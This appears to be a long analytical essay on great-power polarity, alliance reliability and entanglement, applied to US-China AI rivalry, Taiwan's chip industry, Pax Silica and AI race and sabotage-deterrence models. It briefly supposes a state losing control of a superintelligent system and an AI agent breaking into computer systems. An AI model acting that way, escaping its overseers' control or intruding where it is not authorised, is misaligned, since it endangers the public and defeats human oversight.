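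Wayman called power concentrated when the two strongest states held more than half of the great powers' combined capabilities. They held less than that for 34% of the period, and 27% of the great powers' wars began in those years. Wars were slightly less frequent when power was spread out, though the difference could be due to chance. But three-quarters of the wars that began when power was spread out were large, including both world wars, compared with a quarter of those that began when it was concentrated. These shares imply that large wars began about twice as often per year when power was spread out.

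This is the best statistical support for Waltz's view that wars grow larger when there are several great powers, but the correlation shrinks if the cut-off points change. Nation-months also combine the number of states in a war with its length, so a five-year war between two states counts the same as a fifteen-month war among eight, even though only the second has spread.

A larger problem is that Wayman's rule classifies about two-thirds of the years from 1815 to 1965 as bipolar, while Waltz counts only the last twenty. In most of Wayman's "bipolar" years, then, the two leading states held just over half of the capabilities, or somewhat more, and other great powers were close behind. The result supports a claim about concentrated power better than a claim about having exactly two great powers.

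Wayman found that a move towards looser alliances was associated with less war in the twentieth century (a correlation of −0.56, accounting for about a third of the variation), but that looser alliances tended to come before more war in the nineteenth. He suggests that rising hostility may have led both to war and to governments leaving their blocs to keep their options open, but he had no data on hostility to test this.

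By his measure, the blocs were tightest just before the First World War and during the Cold War. Tight blocs preceded both a general war and a long peace between the great powers. This fits the view that blocs are more dangerous when several great powers belong to them than when each bloc has one dominant leader, but the comparison covers only two periods.

Other researchers got opposite results with other measures. Michael Haas concluded in 1970 that bipolar systems have fewer but longer wars. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita counted camps among all states, not only the great powers, and found more war in the twentieth century when there were more camps. Wayman objected that this count gives every camp the same weight, so that in 1960 a camp of Finland and Mongolia added as many possible pairs of opponents as NATO did. He also compared eight published measures of alliance blocs with his own and found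 that some moved in opposite directions. A finding that "bipolarity" raises or lowers the risk of war therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure produced it.

Hopf (1991), in *Polarity, the Offense-Defense Balance, and War*, studied Europe between 1495 and 1559 because it went from several great powers to two in that period. If Waltz was right, Europe should have become more stable. Hopf found that it stayed about as unstable as before. He attributed this to the offence-defence balance, which he defined broadly to include military technology, how easily a conqueror can use what it captures, and what leaders believe about strategy.

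In *Polarity and International Stability*, Midlarsky (1993) replied that the effect of polarity depends on scarcity, so the same change in the number of powers can have different results at different times. This could explain why the sixteenth century does not fit Waltz's theory, but it also makes the theory harder to test because researchers must also measure scarcity.

The offence-defence balance has not done better as a general explanation of how often wars occur. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon argues that war seems to have been less frequent when military technology and organization favoured the attacker. His main example is the nineteenth century, which he calls "extraordinarily peaceful". This contradicts the usual view that easy conquest causes wars. It is weaker evidence against Christensen and Snyder's theory, which concerns how wars spread and depends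 on leaders' beliefs. Neither Hopf's study nor Fearon's tests that theory.

### Which states join a war

Between 1823 and 2003, 40% of wars with more than 1,000 casualties involved more than two countries. In *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, Jackson and Nei (2015) calculate this figure from the Correlates of War data.

Randolph Siverson and Harvey Starr's *The Diffusion of War* (1991) is the best-known study of which states join ongoing wars. For the wars of 1816 to 1965, they looked at which other states had a border or an alliance with a country at war. Either tie made a state more likely to join. Alliances had a stronger effect than borders, and states with both ties were the most likely to join. Most states with at least one tie still stayed out.

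The correlation between alliances and the spread of war is therefore well supported. It is less clear whether alliances cause states to join wars, because governments choose allies partly for shared interests. France and Russia both had reasons to fear Germany before they signed a treaty, and those reasons might have brought them into the same war without one.

Alliances also don't explain why many states join wars. Jackson and Nei checked how many pairs of countries that fought on the same side were allied. On the side that started the war, 61% of the possible pairs were, compared with 33% on the other side. Their data include no war between two groups of three or more countries in which all the members of each group were allied with one another. This suggests that few wars have been fought between two solid blocs. Many states that defend the same country have no pact with one another and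 join because of a border, a separate quarrel or an attack on themselves, as Vasquez argued about 1914.

The data provide little evidence about alliance dependence, which is supposed to connect the number of powers to the decision to join a war. A typical data set records whether two states had an alliance, and what kind, but not how much losing the ally would have mattered. A researcher could use the existing capability figures to calculate each ally's share of the great powers' total strength, the *a / T* of the earlier examples, and test whether states with indispensable allies joined more often. Wayman's result is consistent with that pattern, but he inferred dependence from the concentration of power and did not measure it. The claim that dependence connects the number of powers to the decision to join therefore rests on theory and case studies.

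### How often allies keep their promises

An alliance can spread a war only if its members act on it. Two 1980 studies suggested that they usually do not. Alan Sabrosky found that allies joined wars 27% of the time, while Siverson and Joel King found 23%.

Both figures are based on the assumption that an alliance is a promise to fight in any war an ally enters. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) pointed out that treaties usually promise something narrower, such as help against one named enemy or neutrality in an ally's war. They read the treaties and counted only the wars that triggered a promise. On that basis, states honoured their commitments about three-quarters of the time between 1816 and 1944.

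*Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the data to 2003 and found that the overall rate at which states honoured their commitments fell to 50%, mainly because of the years after 1945. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, examines those cases in detail. Its figures for defence pacts imply that states honoured 36 of 59 commitments before 1945, or 61%, and only 6 of 43 from 1945 to 2003, or 14%.

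Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) are less pessimistic in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, which uses updated data and tries several coding rules. They estimate that states honored about two-thirds of the alliances that wars triggered over two hundred years. They also find lower reliability after the Second World War, particularly for alliances with many members, but a few closely related cases account for the lower figure in that group.

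| Study | Years | What it counted | Share honoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | Whether allies joined the war | 27% |
| Siverson and King | 1815–1965 | Whether allies joined the war | 23% |
| Leeds, Long and Mitchell | 1816–1944 | Promises that the war brought into effect | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | The same, over a longer period | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts only | 1816–2003 | Promises to defend an ally | 41% |
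| Chiba, Johnson and Leeds | About 200 years | Updated data, several coding rules | About 67% |

The fall after 1945 is only weak evidence for Waltz's view that superpowers can do without small allies. If he is right, superpowers should desert such allies more often, but great powers seldom appear in the post-war cases, and weak states make up much of the sample. A small state's failure to help another small state doesn't show whether a superpower needs its followers.

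The American cases are few and unusual. Storm finds five after 1945 in which a war arguably required the United States to defend an ally, and Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count none of these commitments as honoured. Two are from the Taiwan Strait crises of the 1950s, one is from the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, and two are from the 1969 Football War between El Salvador and Honduras. The United States had promised to defend both El Salvador and Honduras under the same inter-American treaties, so it could not have fought for one without fighting the other.

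Whether an ally counts as having helped can depend on how help is defined, as the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis shows. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count a state as taking part in a war if it sends at least 1,000 troops or loses at least 100 people in battle. American conduct in 1958 is hard to see as a plain case of desertion. The United States sent a large fleet, escorted Nationalist supply ships part of the way to Quemoy and provided missiles for Chiang's aircraft. China did not take the island. The defence treaty between the United States and Taiwan did not clearly cover Quemoy, and like most American defence treaties it only bound each side to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes".

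The data also leave out wars that the United States joined without a treaty, so its decision to fight for South Korea in 1950 does not count as a kept promise. The United States after 1945 therefore appears completely unreliable in the data set but over-committed in histories of the Cold War.

### Which alliances wars put to the test

The fall may also reflect which alliances went through a war. Wars tested 53% of the 104 defence alliances active between 1816 and 1944, but only 19% of the 178 active between 1945 and 2003. NATO is not among those tested, because the data cover only wars between states and its one invocation of Article 5 followed a terrorist group's attacks on 11 September 2001.

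Storm argues that the most reliable alliances are the least likely to be tested, because potential attackers believe in them. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that members of 80 firm alliances would keep their promises 90% of the time, and members of 20 doubtful ones 20% of the time. If wars tested all 100 alliances, the recorded rate would be 76%. If attackers avoided all but 10 of the firm alliances and went to war against all 20 doubtful ones, the recorded rate would be 43% (13 kept promises out of 30), though no alliance had become less reliable.

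This effect is probably smaller than the example suggests. Johnson and Wolford (2023), in *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, studied disputes between 1816 and 2000. They treated a large rise or fall in an ally's military strength as a sign that it might no longer value the alliance. States with doubtful allies were more likely to face a challenge, but those disputes were less likely to escalate, since a state that expects to fight alone has good reason to make concessions. If the members of 10 of the 20 doubtful alliances made concessions before a war began, the recorded rate in the example would rise to 55%. Because attackers avoid firm alliances and the members of doubtful ones avoid war, the alliances tested in war are a biased sample of both kinds.

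The same study bears on the claim that alliances make their members reckless. It found that reliable alliances deter more disputes, but that disputes escalate more often when deterrence fails. The second finding leaves open the possibility that a firm promise emboldens an ally. But like the model of Fang, Johnson and Leeds, the study covers states that others challenged, not allies that start disputes. Beckley's count of American disputes is limited in a different way, because it covers only one powerful state that could often set its own terms.

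Domestic politics does not seem to explain much of the variation either. Mark Nieman and Douglas Gibler, writing for IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, report that a state's reliability depends on its geopolitical situation and its opportunities to break its commitments, not on whether it is a democracy. This agrees with Waltz's preference for explanations outside the state, but a geopolitical situation includes much more than the number of great powers.

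### Why alliance networks became stable

One change in alliances fits Waltz's theory, which predicts that alignments become rigid in a two-power world. Jackson and Nei calculate that an alliance in force in any given year between 1816 and 1950 had a 70% chance of still existing five years later. From 1950 to the early 2000s, the chance was 95%. The average number of alliances per state also rose, from 2.5 before 1951 to 10.5 afterwards. Some of that growth comes from large treaties, since a fifteen-member pact gives each member fourteen allies.

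Jackson and Nei explain the change differently, with a model of alliance networks. In the model, a country can attack together with any of its allies, and the victim can call on those of its own allies that are not among the attackers. The stronger side wins, after an adjustment for any advantage of attack or defence. A network is "war-stable" if it meets three conditions:

- No country is open to a successful attack.
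- No two countries could make a third one open to attack by forming a new alliance.
- Every alliance is needed, because without it both partners would be open to attack.

These conditions are very hard to meet when neither attack nor defence has an advantage. Suppose four countries, A, B, C and D, each have a strength of 10. If nobody has an ally, A and B can join forces and overrun C. If A is allied with B, and C with D, an attack by either pair would meet an equal force, so nobody is in immediate danger. But if B also allies with C, then D's only ally has joined the other side, and A, B and C can attack D with a strength of 30 against 10. Even if all four are allied with one another, any three can still turn on the fourth.

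Every other arrangement of the four also fails. The case of two pairs is the most relevant to the argument about allies because it matches the earlier world of four great powers in two blocs. The danger in this model is that a power's partner will find a better offer, whereas in Waltz's account it is that each power clings to its partner.

Trade can make the network stable by giving countries a reason to keep ties they do not need for defence and by making a friendly country worth more than a conquered one. Suppose all four countries are allied and trade with one another, each tie is worth 4 a year to each partner, and keeping it up costs 1. If three countries conquered the fourth, each would gain spoils worth 3 a year but lose trade worth 4, so none would attack. None would drop an alliance either, since it would lose 4 to save 1.

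Over the long run, wars became rarer as trade grew. Between 1820 and 1959, the average pair of countries fought 0.00056 wars a year, and from 1960 to 2000 it fought 0.00005. The number of countries had grown so much that many pairs were too far apart to fight, but the rate per country also fell, from 0.012 to 0.004. Jackson and Nei also find that countries that trade heavily with their allies fight fewer wars overall.

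The timing fits their explanation poorly, though. World exports were about the same share of output in 1913, shortly before a world war, as in 1973, during a period with no war between great powers (11.9% and 11.7%). Wars also became rarer before trade had recovered. If the comparison starts ten years earlier, the rate of war for 1950–2000 is 0.00006, which implies something like 0.0001 for the 1950s. That is about a sixth of the rate before 1950, even though exports were still a smaller share of output than in 1913.

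Other studies of trade and conflict also disagree, which suggests that no simple rule links the two. Katherine Barbieri found that very high economic interdependence in Europe between 1870 and 1938 sometimes went with more conflict. Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig found that between 1950 and 2000, more trade between two countries made conflict between them less likely, but more trade with everyone else made it more likely. Jackson and Nei stress that incomes, technology and the number of democracies were changing over the same years.

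### Two powers and nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the most serious rival explanation for the long peace, because they arrived at the same time as the two-power system. Opposing powers have both had them since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The table sorts the years since 1700 by the number of great powers, using Waltz's count, and by whether opposing powers had nuclear weapons.

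| | No rival nuclear arsenals | Rival nuclear arsenals |
|---|---|---|
| Several great powers | 1700–1945, many great-power wars | No agreed case |
| Two great powers | 1945–49, no great-power war | 1949–91, no great-power war |

The Cold War differs from earlier periods in both respects, so comparing it with 1914 cannot separate their effects. The Korean War does not fit neatly in the table, because if China was already a great power, there were three and the period was not bipolar.

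Some studies mix the two causes in their definitions. Wayman defines a system as bipolar when two hostile states are strong enough to defend themselves without help. His example is the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1960s, which could each strike back after a nuclear attack. But most of the years he counts as bipolar came before 1945, so the finding that wars stay smaller when power is concentrated does not depend only on the nuclear age.

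Jackson and Nei argue that nuclear weapons alone cannot explain the post-war pattern. If defence became strong enough everywhere, all alliances would lapse because no country would need allies. In the four-country example, this happens once a defender can hold off three times its own strength. States made more alliances after 1945, so Jackson and Nei conclude that something else, such as trade, must have kept those alliances together. The argument explains alliances better than it explains peace. Only a few countries had nuclear weapons, and many others wanted a treaty with one that did. Nuclear weapons could therefore have kept the superpowers from fighting each other and given smaller states a reason to stay allied with them.

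The peace from 1945 to 1991 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Levy counts three great-power wars between 1900 and 1945. If such wars had continued to break out at random at the same average rate, the chance of none in the later period would be about 5%, or about 13% if only the two world wars count. So something probably changed after 1945, but luck could explain a good part of the difference, particularly if the rate was already declining.

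The two-power system ended with the Soviet Union in 1991, and great powers have not fought each other since, which suggests that peace did not require exactly two of them. But most scholars counted only one great power for much of that time, so those years do not show what several would do. Waltz's theory and the nuclear explanation differ most about a system of several great powers that could each retaliate after a nuclear attack. The data include no such system, unless today's counts as one.

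## Two leading AI states and the allies they depend on

The United States and China lead the world in AI, but most of the chips behind the American lead come from Taiwan, an island of about 23 million people. The leading AI actors here are the two states, not the companies that build the models. Waltz, Christensen and Snyder wrote about armies and territory, so applying their reasoning to AI is an inference.

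### Four conditions

The argument about allies needs four conditions before it can apply:

1. No authority above the actors can make them keep their agreements.
2. Losing an ally, or falling behind, would threaten an actor's security and not only its profits.
3. Allies can add to one another's capability, or a rival can seize it.
4. There are few leading actors, and they are nearly equal in strength.

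The first condition holds. The two governments have agreed to talk about AI, but no court or agency could punish either for breaking a promise.

The second holds in part. In the January 2026 proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), President Trump accepted a finding that reliance on foreign chips threatens national security. The proclamation also imposed a 25% tariff on some advanced chips, and governments that want tariffs have a reason to describe an industry as vital. Even so, the military need is real, because radar, missile guidance and cybersecurity systems all need chips. But both countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack, so neither depends on AI for its survival today.

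Allies can pool what AI requires. The American company Nvidia designs chips that a Taiwanese firm makes with Dutch machines and fits with Korean memory. Seizing the ability to make chips is harder, because a conqueror that occupied a chip plant would soon need parts, chemicals and engineers from abroad. Models are easier to obtain. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. A rival can therefore gain much of the leader's model capability without conquering anyone, and defending an ally does little to prevent this.

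Sources disagree about the fourth condition. By Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that Stanford University researchers think the gap has "effectively closed". They found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that the best American model was 2.7% ahead in March 2026. The two estimates of the gap are compatible, because a small difference in scores can take months to close, but the sources contradict each other on whether a Chinese model has led at any point since early 2025.

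The two countries are much less equal in compute, the processing power used to train and run models. In Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Venkat Somala estimates that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. China can use more compute than Huawei supplies, since Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad and smugglers bring in chips. Even so, if chips matter most, the United States is far ahead. That lead would let it ignore its allies if it made the chips itself.

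### Chips, lithography and memory

A great power's freedom from its allies seems to depend more on its self-sufficiency than on the number of great powers, and the United States is far from self-sufficient in chips. The country fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it requires, according to the proclamation. The International Trade Administration's *Taiwan Country Commercial Guide* puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge chip manufacturing at more than 90%. One company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

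TSMC in turn relies on the Netherlands. Chipmakers print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that do this, as the Stimson Center's *Semiconductor Nationalism and the Global Chip Supply Chain* explains. ASML also depends on the United States, because it gets its light sources from a subsidiary in San Diego. This has helped Washington influence where the machines go, and the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe has less bargaining power than ASML's position might suggest because it has no cohesive industrial policy for chips.

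AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. Counterpoint Research estimated that two South Korean companies shipped most of the world's supply in the second quarter of 2025, with SK Hynix at 62% and Samsung at 17%. The American company Micron shipped the other 21%, but it makes much of its advanced memory in Taiwan and Japan.

China relies less on friendly states, largely because the United States and its partners refuse to supply it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, at least by rated performance. It attributes this to a pause in Nvidia's official exports, though Nvidia was preparing to sell China a more advanced chip. Somala expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.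 China thus has few allies that could entangle it over chips, but this independence leaves it with much less compute. China also has leverage because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that many electronic products require. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on exporting them, then suspended most of the new rules.

### A crisis over Taiwan

Taiwan's economy is about a thirtieth the size of America's and produces about 2% of the combined output of the United States, China and Taiwan. If strength meant only economic output, losing Taiwan would barely change the balance. But Taiwan also has more than 90% of the three countries' combined capacity to make leading-edge chips. The superpower in the earlier 220-unit world could safely lose a small ally because that example had only one kind of strength, and the ally had little of it. A small ally that supplies most of a critical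 input can be indispensable even when there are only two great powers.

The United States has had no defence treaty with Taiwan since 1980. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 provides for arms sales but contains no promise to fight. In the 1950s American leaders risked war over small offshore islands, but today the United States has a large material interest in Taiwan itself.

Suppose Taiwan's government takes a step towards formal independence against American advice, and China responds by turning back ships that carry natural gas to the island. Taiwan uses gas for nearly half its electricity, and its rules have required importers to hold only about eleven days' supply, so chip plants could stop without any fighting. Klingler-Vidra (2026), in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, expects that losing Taiwan's chip output for even days or weeks would affect the supply and price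 of many products worldwide.

The damage to American AI would depend on what other supplies were available. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In the following hypothetical example, the United States starts with 100 units of compute, which would normally grow at that rate to 330 after one year and 1,089 after two. The percentages compare the result with that normal growth.

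| New chips still available | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 (30%) | 100 (9%) |
| Plants elsewhere meet 10% of demand | 123 (37%) | 199 (18%) |
| The same, with a stockpile equal to six months of first-year demand | 238 (72%) | 314 (29%) |
| Plants elsewhere meet 40% of demand | 192 (58%) | 496 (46%) |

A chip stockpile helps most in the first year of a crisis, while plants elsewhere help more in a long one. The stockpile would probably be worth less than the table suggests, because AI chips improve quickly and stored ones would soon be outdated. A company that stores new chips also cannot use them while its competitors train models.

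Even with no new chips, the United States would keep the 100 units of compute it had. If China started with a tenth as much and doubled it every year, it would need a little over three years to catch up. Losing Taiwan's output would therefore stop American compute from growing long before China overtook the United States. Germany's rivals in 1914 feared that an ally might fall within weeks. A chip shortage would work more slowly and leave more time to negotiate. It would also hurt China, which buys many of its chips from Taiwan.

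Fighting might not save the supply either. Suppose that losing Taiwan's chips would do the United States 25 units of harm and a war would do it 10, as in the earlier example of four equal powers. Protecting the chips would justify a war only if fighting raised the chance of keeping them by more than 40 percentage points. That would be hard because chip plants need steady power, imported chemicals and foreign technicians, and a single missile could close one for months. A war to rescue TSMC could destroy the company, whereas Austria-Hungary's army would still have been useful to Germany after a successful rescue.

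Reliance on Taiwan's chips therefore gives Washington more reason to prevent a war than to join one that has begun. It is also a reason to restrain Taipei, although Taiwanese leaders may not believe an American threat to stand aside. An American president might also fight for Taiwan's democracy, Japan's security or the confidence of other allies.

China could not count on capturing a working industry. In *Broken Nest* (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chip plants if China invaded. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the most advanced chipmaking machines. Such measures would make conquest less valuable to China without reducing the loss to the United States.

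### New plants and Taiwan's fear of abandonment

TSMC is building a second base in Arizona. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that the first plant is increasing its output and contributing to profits. The company planned to start installing equipment at the second plant in the last quarter of 2026 and at the third in September 2027. It has since raised its planned American investment from $165 billion to $265 billion, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs*, but has given no construction timeline for the additional plants.

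Chips made in Arizona may still depend on Taiwan, because TSMC's customers send much of their Arizona output there for advanced packaging, which combines several chips into a single AI processor. 정's *TSMC “美애리조나에 패키징 공장…2029년 이전 구축*, a Korean report that draws on Reuters, describes TSMC's plan to package chips in Arizona before 2029. Amkor, an American company, aims to open a packaging plant there in early 2028. Until one of these plants is running, a blockade of Taiwan could hold up many chips already made in the United States.

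In January 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said he wanted to move 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called this impossible. J. Travis Mosier, a former US Commerce Department official, expects more production to go to Arizona but thinks TSMC will "always keep the crown jewels in Taiwan" (AmCham Taiwan, *How Long Can Taiwan Ride the AI Wave?*, 2026). The Stimson Center expects Taiwan to continue making most advanced chips for the foreseeable future because its suppliers and skilled workers are hard to reproduce elsewhere.

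Taiwan has a political reason to keep its best chip plants at home. Many Taiwanese see the industry as a "silicon shield" that gives other countries a stake in the island's safety. As the United States makes more of its own chips, it becomes less likely to be drawn into a war over Taiwan, and Taiwan has more reason to fear abandonment. Glenn Snyder described the same trade-off in military alliances.

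### Pax Silica and other promises about supply

The United States has also tried to spread its dependence over more partners, mainly through Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply chains behind AI. The United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed its founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. In *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025), they agreed to cooperate on chips, AI models, energy, minerals and transport, and to reduce "excessive dependencies". The declaration does not commit them to defend one another.

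The coalition grew quickly. The European Commission signed for the EU in June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Kertai (2026), in *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, counts 25 signatories by August and 35 countries that signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. In November ten participants went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They called the protection of sensitive technology and critical infrastructure a "shared endeavor", affirmed that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all", and proposed five working groups.

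That wording resembles the language of a defence pact, but Pax Silica's members have promised to cooperate on trade, investment and protection of technology. An alliance, as Rubin defines it, concerns the use of military force. A Pax Silica member could stay out of a war over another member's ports or chip plants without breaking a promise to fight. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* describes the original declaration as an expression of serious intent that does not appear to bind its signatories like a treaty.

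Taiwan, the most important supplier, has not signed the San Francisco Declaration. It endorsed Pax Silica in a joint statement with the United States on 27 January 2026, which the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* discusses. The two sides signed the statement through the unofficial offices they use in place of embassies. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists the Netherlands among the members in June. Taiwan supplies advanced chips, the Netherlands supplies lithography machines, and South Korea supplies most high-bandwidth memory, but only South Korea signed the declaration. A critic in Asia Times objected that Pax Silica offered nothing new on Taiwan and no concrete proposals on rare earths.

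Some older alliances have absorbed these economic goals. The *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2025) declared that economic security cooperation had become "an indispensable part" of the two countries' alliance. The United States already has a treaty duty to defend Japan, so the statement adds an economic interest to an existing military commitment. It created no military commitment to Qatar or the United Arab Emirates, which also signed the San Francisco Declaration.

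A coalition of this kind could make entanglement less likely if it gives the United States several suppliers of each input, so that no single partner is indispensable. It could make entanglement more likely if it concentrates production among the members, because each would have more to lose from a war in another's region. After the Iran war of 2026 stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz for several weeks, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, treated it as a lesson about the routes and cables AI depends on. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers see Pax Silica as a club whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, but it sees the initiative mainly as a way to promote American technology. If Carnegie is right, the partners may come to depend on Washington more than Washington depends on them.

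### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A state can also sabotage a rival that is moving ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence based on the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

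Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reason that a state about to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, would endanger its rivals. It might use the system to dominate everyone else, or it might lose control of the system and everyone might suffer. Rivals would therefore try to stop the project, first by spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing data centres. Expecting this, no state would openly bid for dominance. They recommend that states make the steps of escalation clear and build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

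Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, in a 2025 commentary for RAND, argued that MAIM could encourage the conflict it is meant to prevent. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM requires it to strike first, against a project whose progress it may misjudge. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on that risk of misjudgment. A government may not know that a rival's researchers have found a more efficient way to train a model, though it can see a missile test. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that sabotage would work reliably enough to deter anyone. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered that deterrence is still the best option.

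Most of this debate concerns two rivals, and allies play a small part in it. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats Taiwan mainly as a weakness in the supply chain and recommends making AI chips in the United States in case China invades. It also recommends that states keep advanced chips away from terrorists and other dangerous groups. The critics mostly ask whether the United States and China could deter each other.

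The general theory suggests allies would matter more than this. An attack on a data centre in the United States would be an attack on a nuclear power, so China might prefer to slow the American project by stopping chips from leaving Taiwan. American companies are also building data centres abroad, including in the United Arab Emirates, and an attacker might consider it less dangerous to strike there. In these cases the leader's AI project would endanger the ally, whereas the usual worry is that a small ally will draw its large protector into a war. An ally that hosted such a project would have reason to ask how the leader would protect it.

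Sabotage could also be hard to tell from an accident, though a new arrangement between Washington and Beijing might help. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents after Trump and Xi met in September 2026. The American side calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese text refers simply to AI, though China's foreign ministry, quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, said it respected the American wording.

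In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo suggests that the two governments would be likely to use the channel if an AI agent broke into computer systems in either country. He points out that both would first have to make their own companies report incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but its account is consistent with the September announcements.

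The announced terms cover AI risks and incidents, not Taiwan or the supply of chips. The talks are bilateral, so the allies that supply the United States take no part. The superpowers settled the Cuban missile crisis in much the same way, without including Cuba or Turkey.

### When a short lead looks decisive

The belief that a short lead in AI is decisive could affect alliances much as the belief that attack was easy did before 1914. A leading state that thought a few months' advantage might settle the rivalry permanently could not risk waiting while a blockade delayed its chip supply.

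This belief could make American leaders much more willing to fight. The earlier calculation assumed a loss of 25 from losing Taiwan's chips and a loss of 10 from fighting, so war had to raise the chance of keeping the chips by more than 40 percentage points to be worthwhile. If leaders thought a lasting chip shortage would hand China a decisive lead, and put that loss at 100, an increase of just over 10 points would justify the same war. China's leaders might reason in the same way and decide to cut off the supply before the American lead became permanent.

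Some writers expect a short lead to be decisive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a one-to-three-year lead in superintelligence could bring overwhelming military superiority. His main reason is that AI systems able to do AI research would speed up their own improvement, so a small lead would grow. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that new technology spreads through an economy only as fast as people and organizations can change. An army would likewise need time to test new systems, buy equipment and retrain its soldiers.

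The record so far favours the second view. By Epoch AI's measure, the United States has led for more than three years, by up to fourteen months, without gaining anything like military dominance over China. Competitors have copied each advance within months. But no country has yet led in AI that can do most AI research without people, so this record may be a poor guide to the effects of such a lead. The large American advantage in compute could matter much more if research came to depend mainly on the number of chips available.

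Even a very large AI lead would have to overcome nuclear deterrence to be decisive in war. An AI system would have to help its owner find hidden submarines and mobile missiles, or stop nearly all the warheads they launched, and that would require sensors, interceptors and other equipment that take years to build. A rival might still fear that such a breakthrough was close, and as in 1914, that fear could drive policy whether or not it was justified. China's belief that it can catch up with the United States also gives both sides a reason to hurry. At a Council on Foreign Relations panel that VOA covered, Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the council, said that China remains close enough to hold that belief.

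### Racing without allies

Two states can endanger everyone by rushing to build AI, even if neither has an ally. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this risk as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus precautions. The more precautions the winner has taken, the more likely its AI is to be safe.

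Suppose capability and precautions are each measured from 0 to 1. One team has a capability of 0.8, its rival has 0.5, and each knows the other's level. Each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster. The leader can then set its precautions no higher than 0.3, the size of its lead. If it chose 0.4, its rival could win by cutting its own precautions to just under 0.1. The leader's AI therefore has a 30% chance of being safe and a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If each team considered the other's victory only half as bad as a disaster, the leader could double its precautions to 0.6, and the risk would fall to 40%.

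The leading team's lead is usually smaller when there are more teams. The table shows the model applied to teams that share the same extreme hostility and have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Average lead | Risk if all capabilities are known | Risk if no team knows any capability, including its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 80% | 75% |
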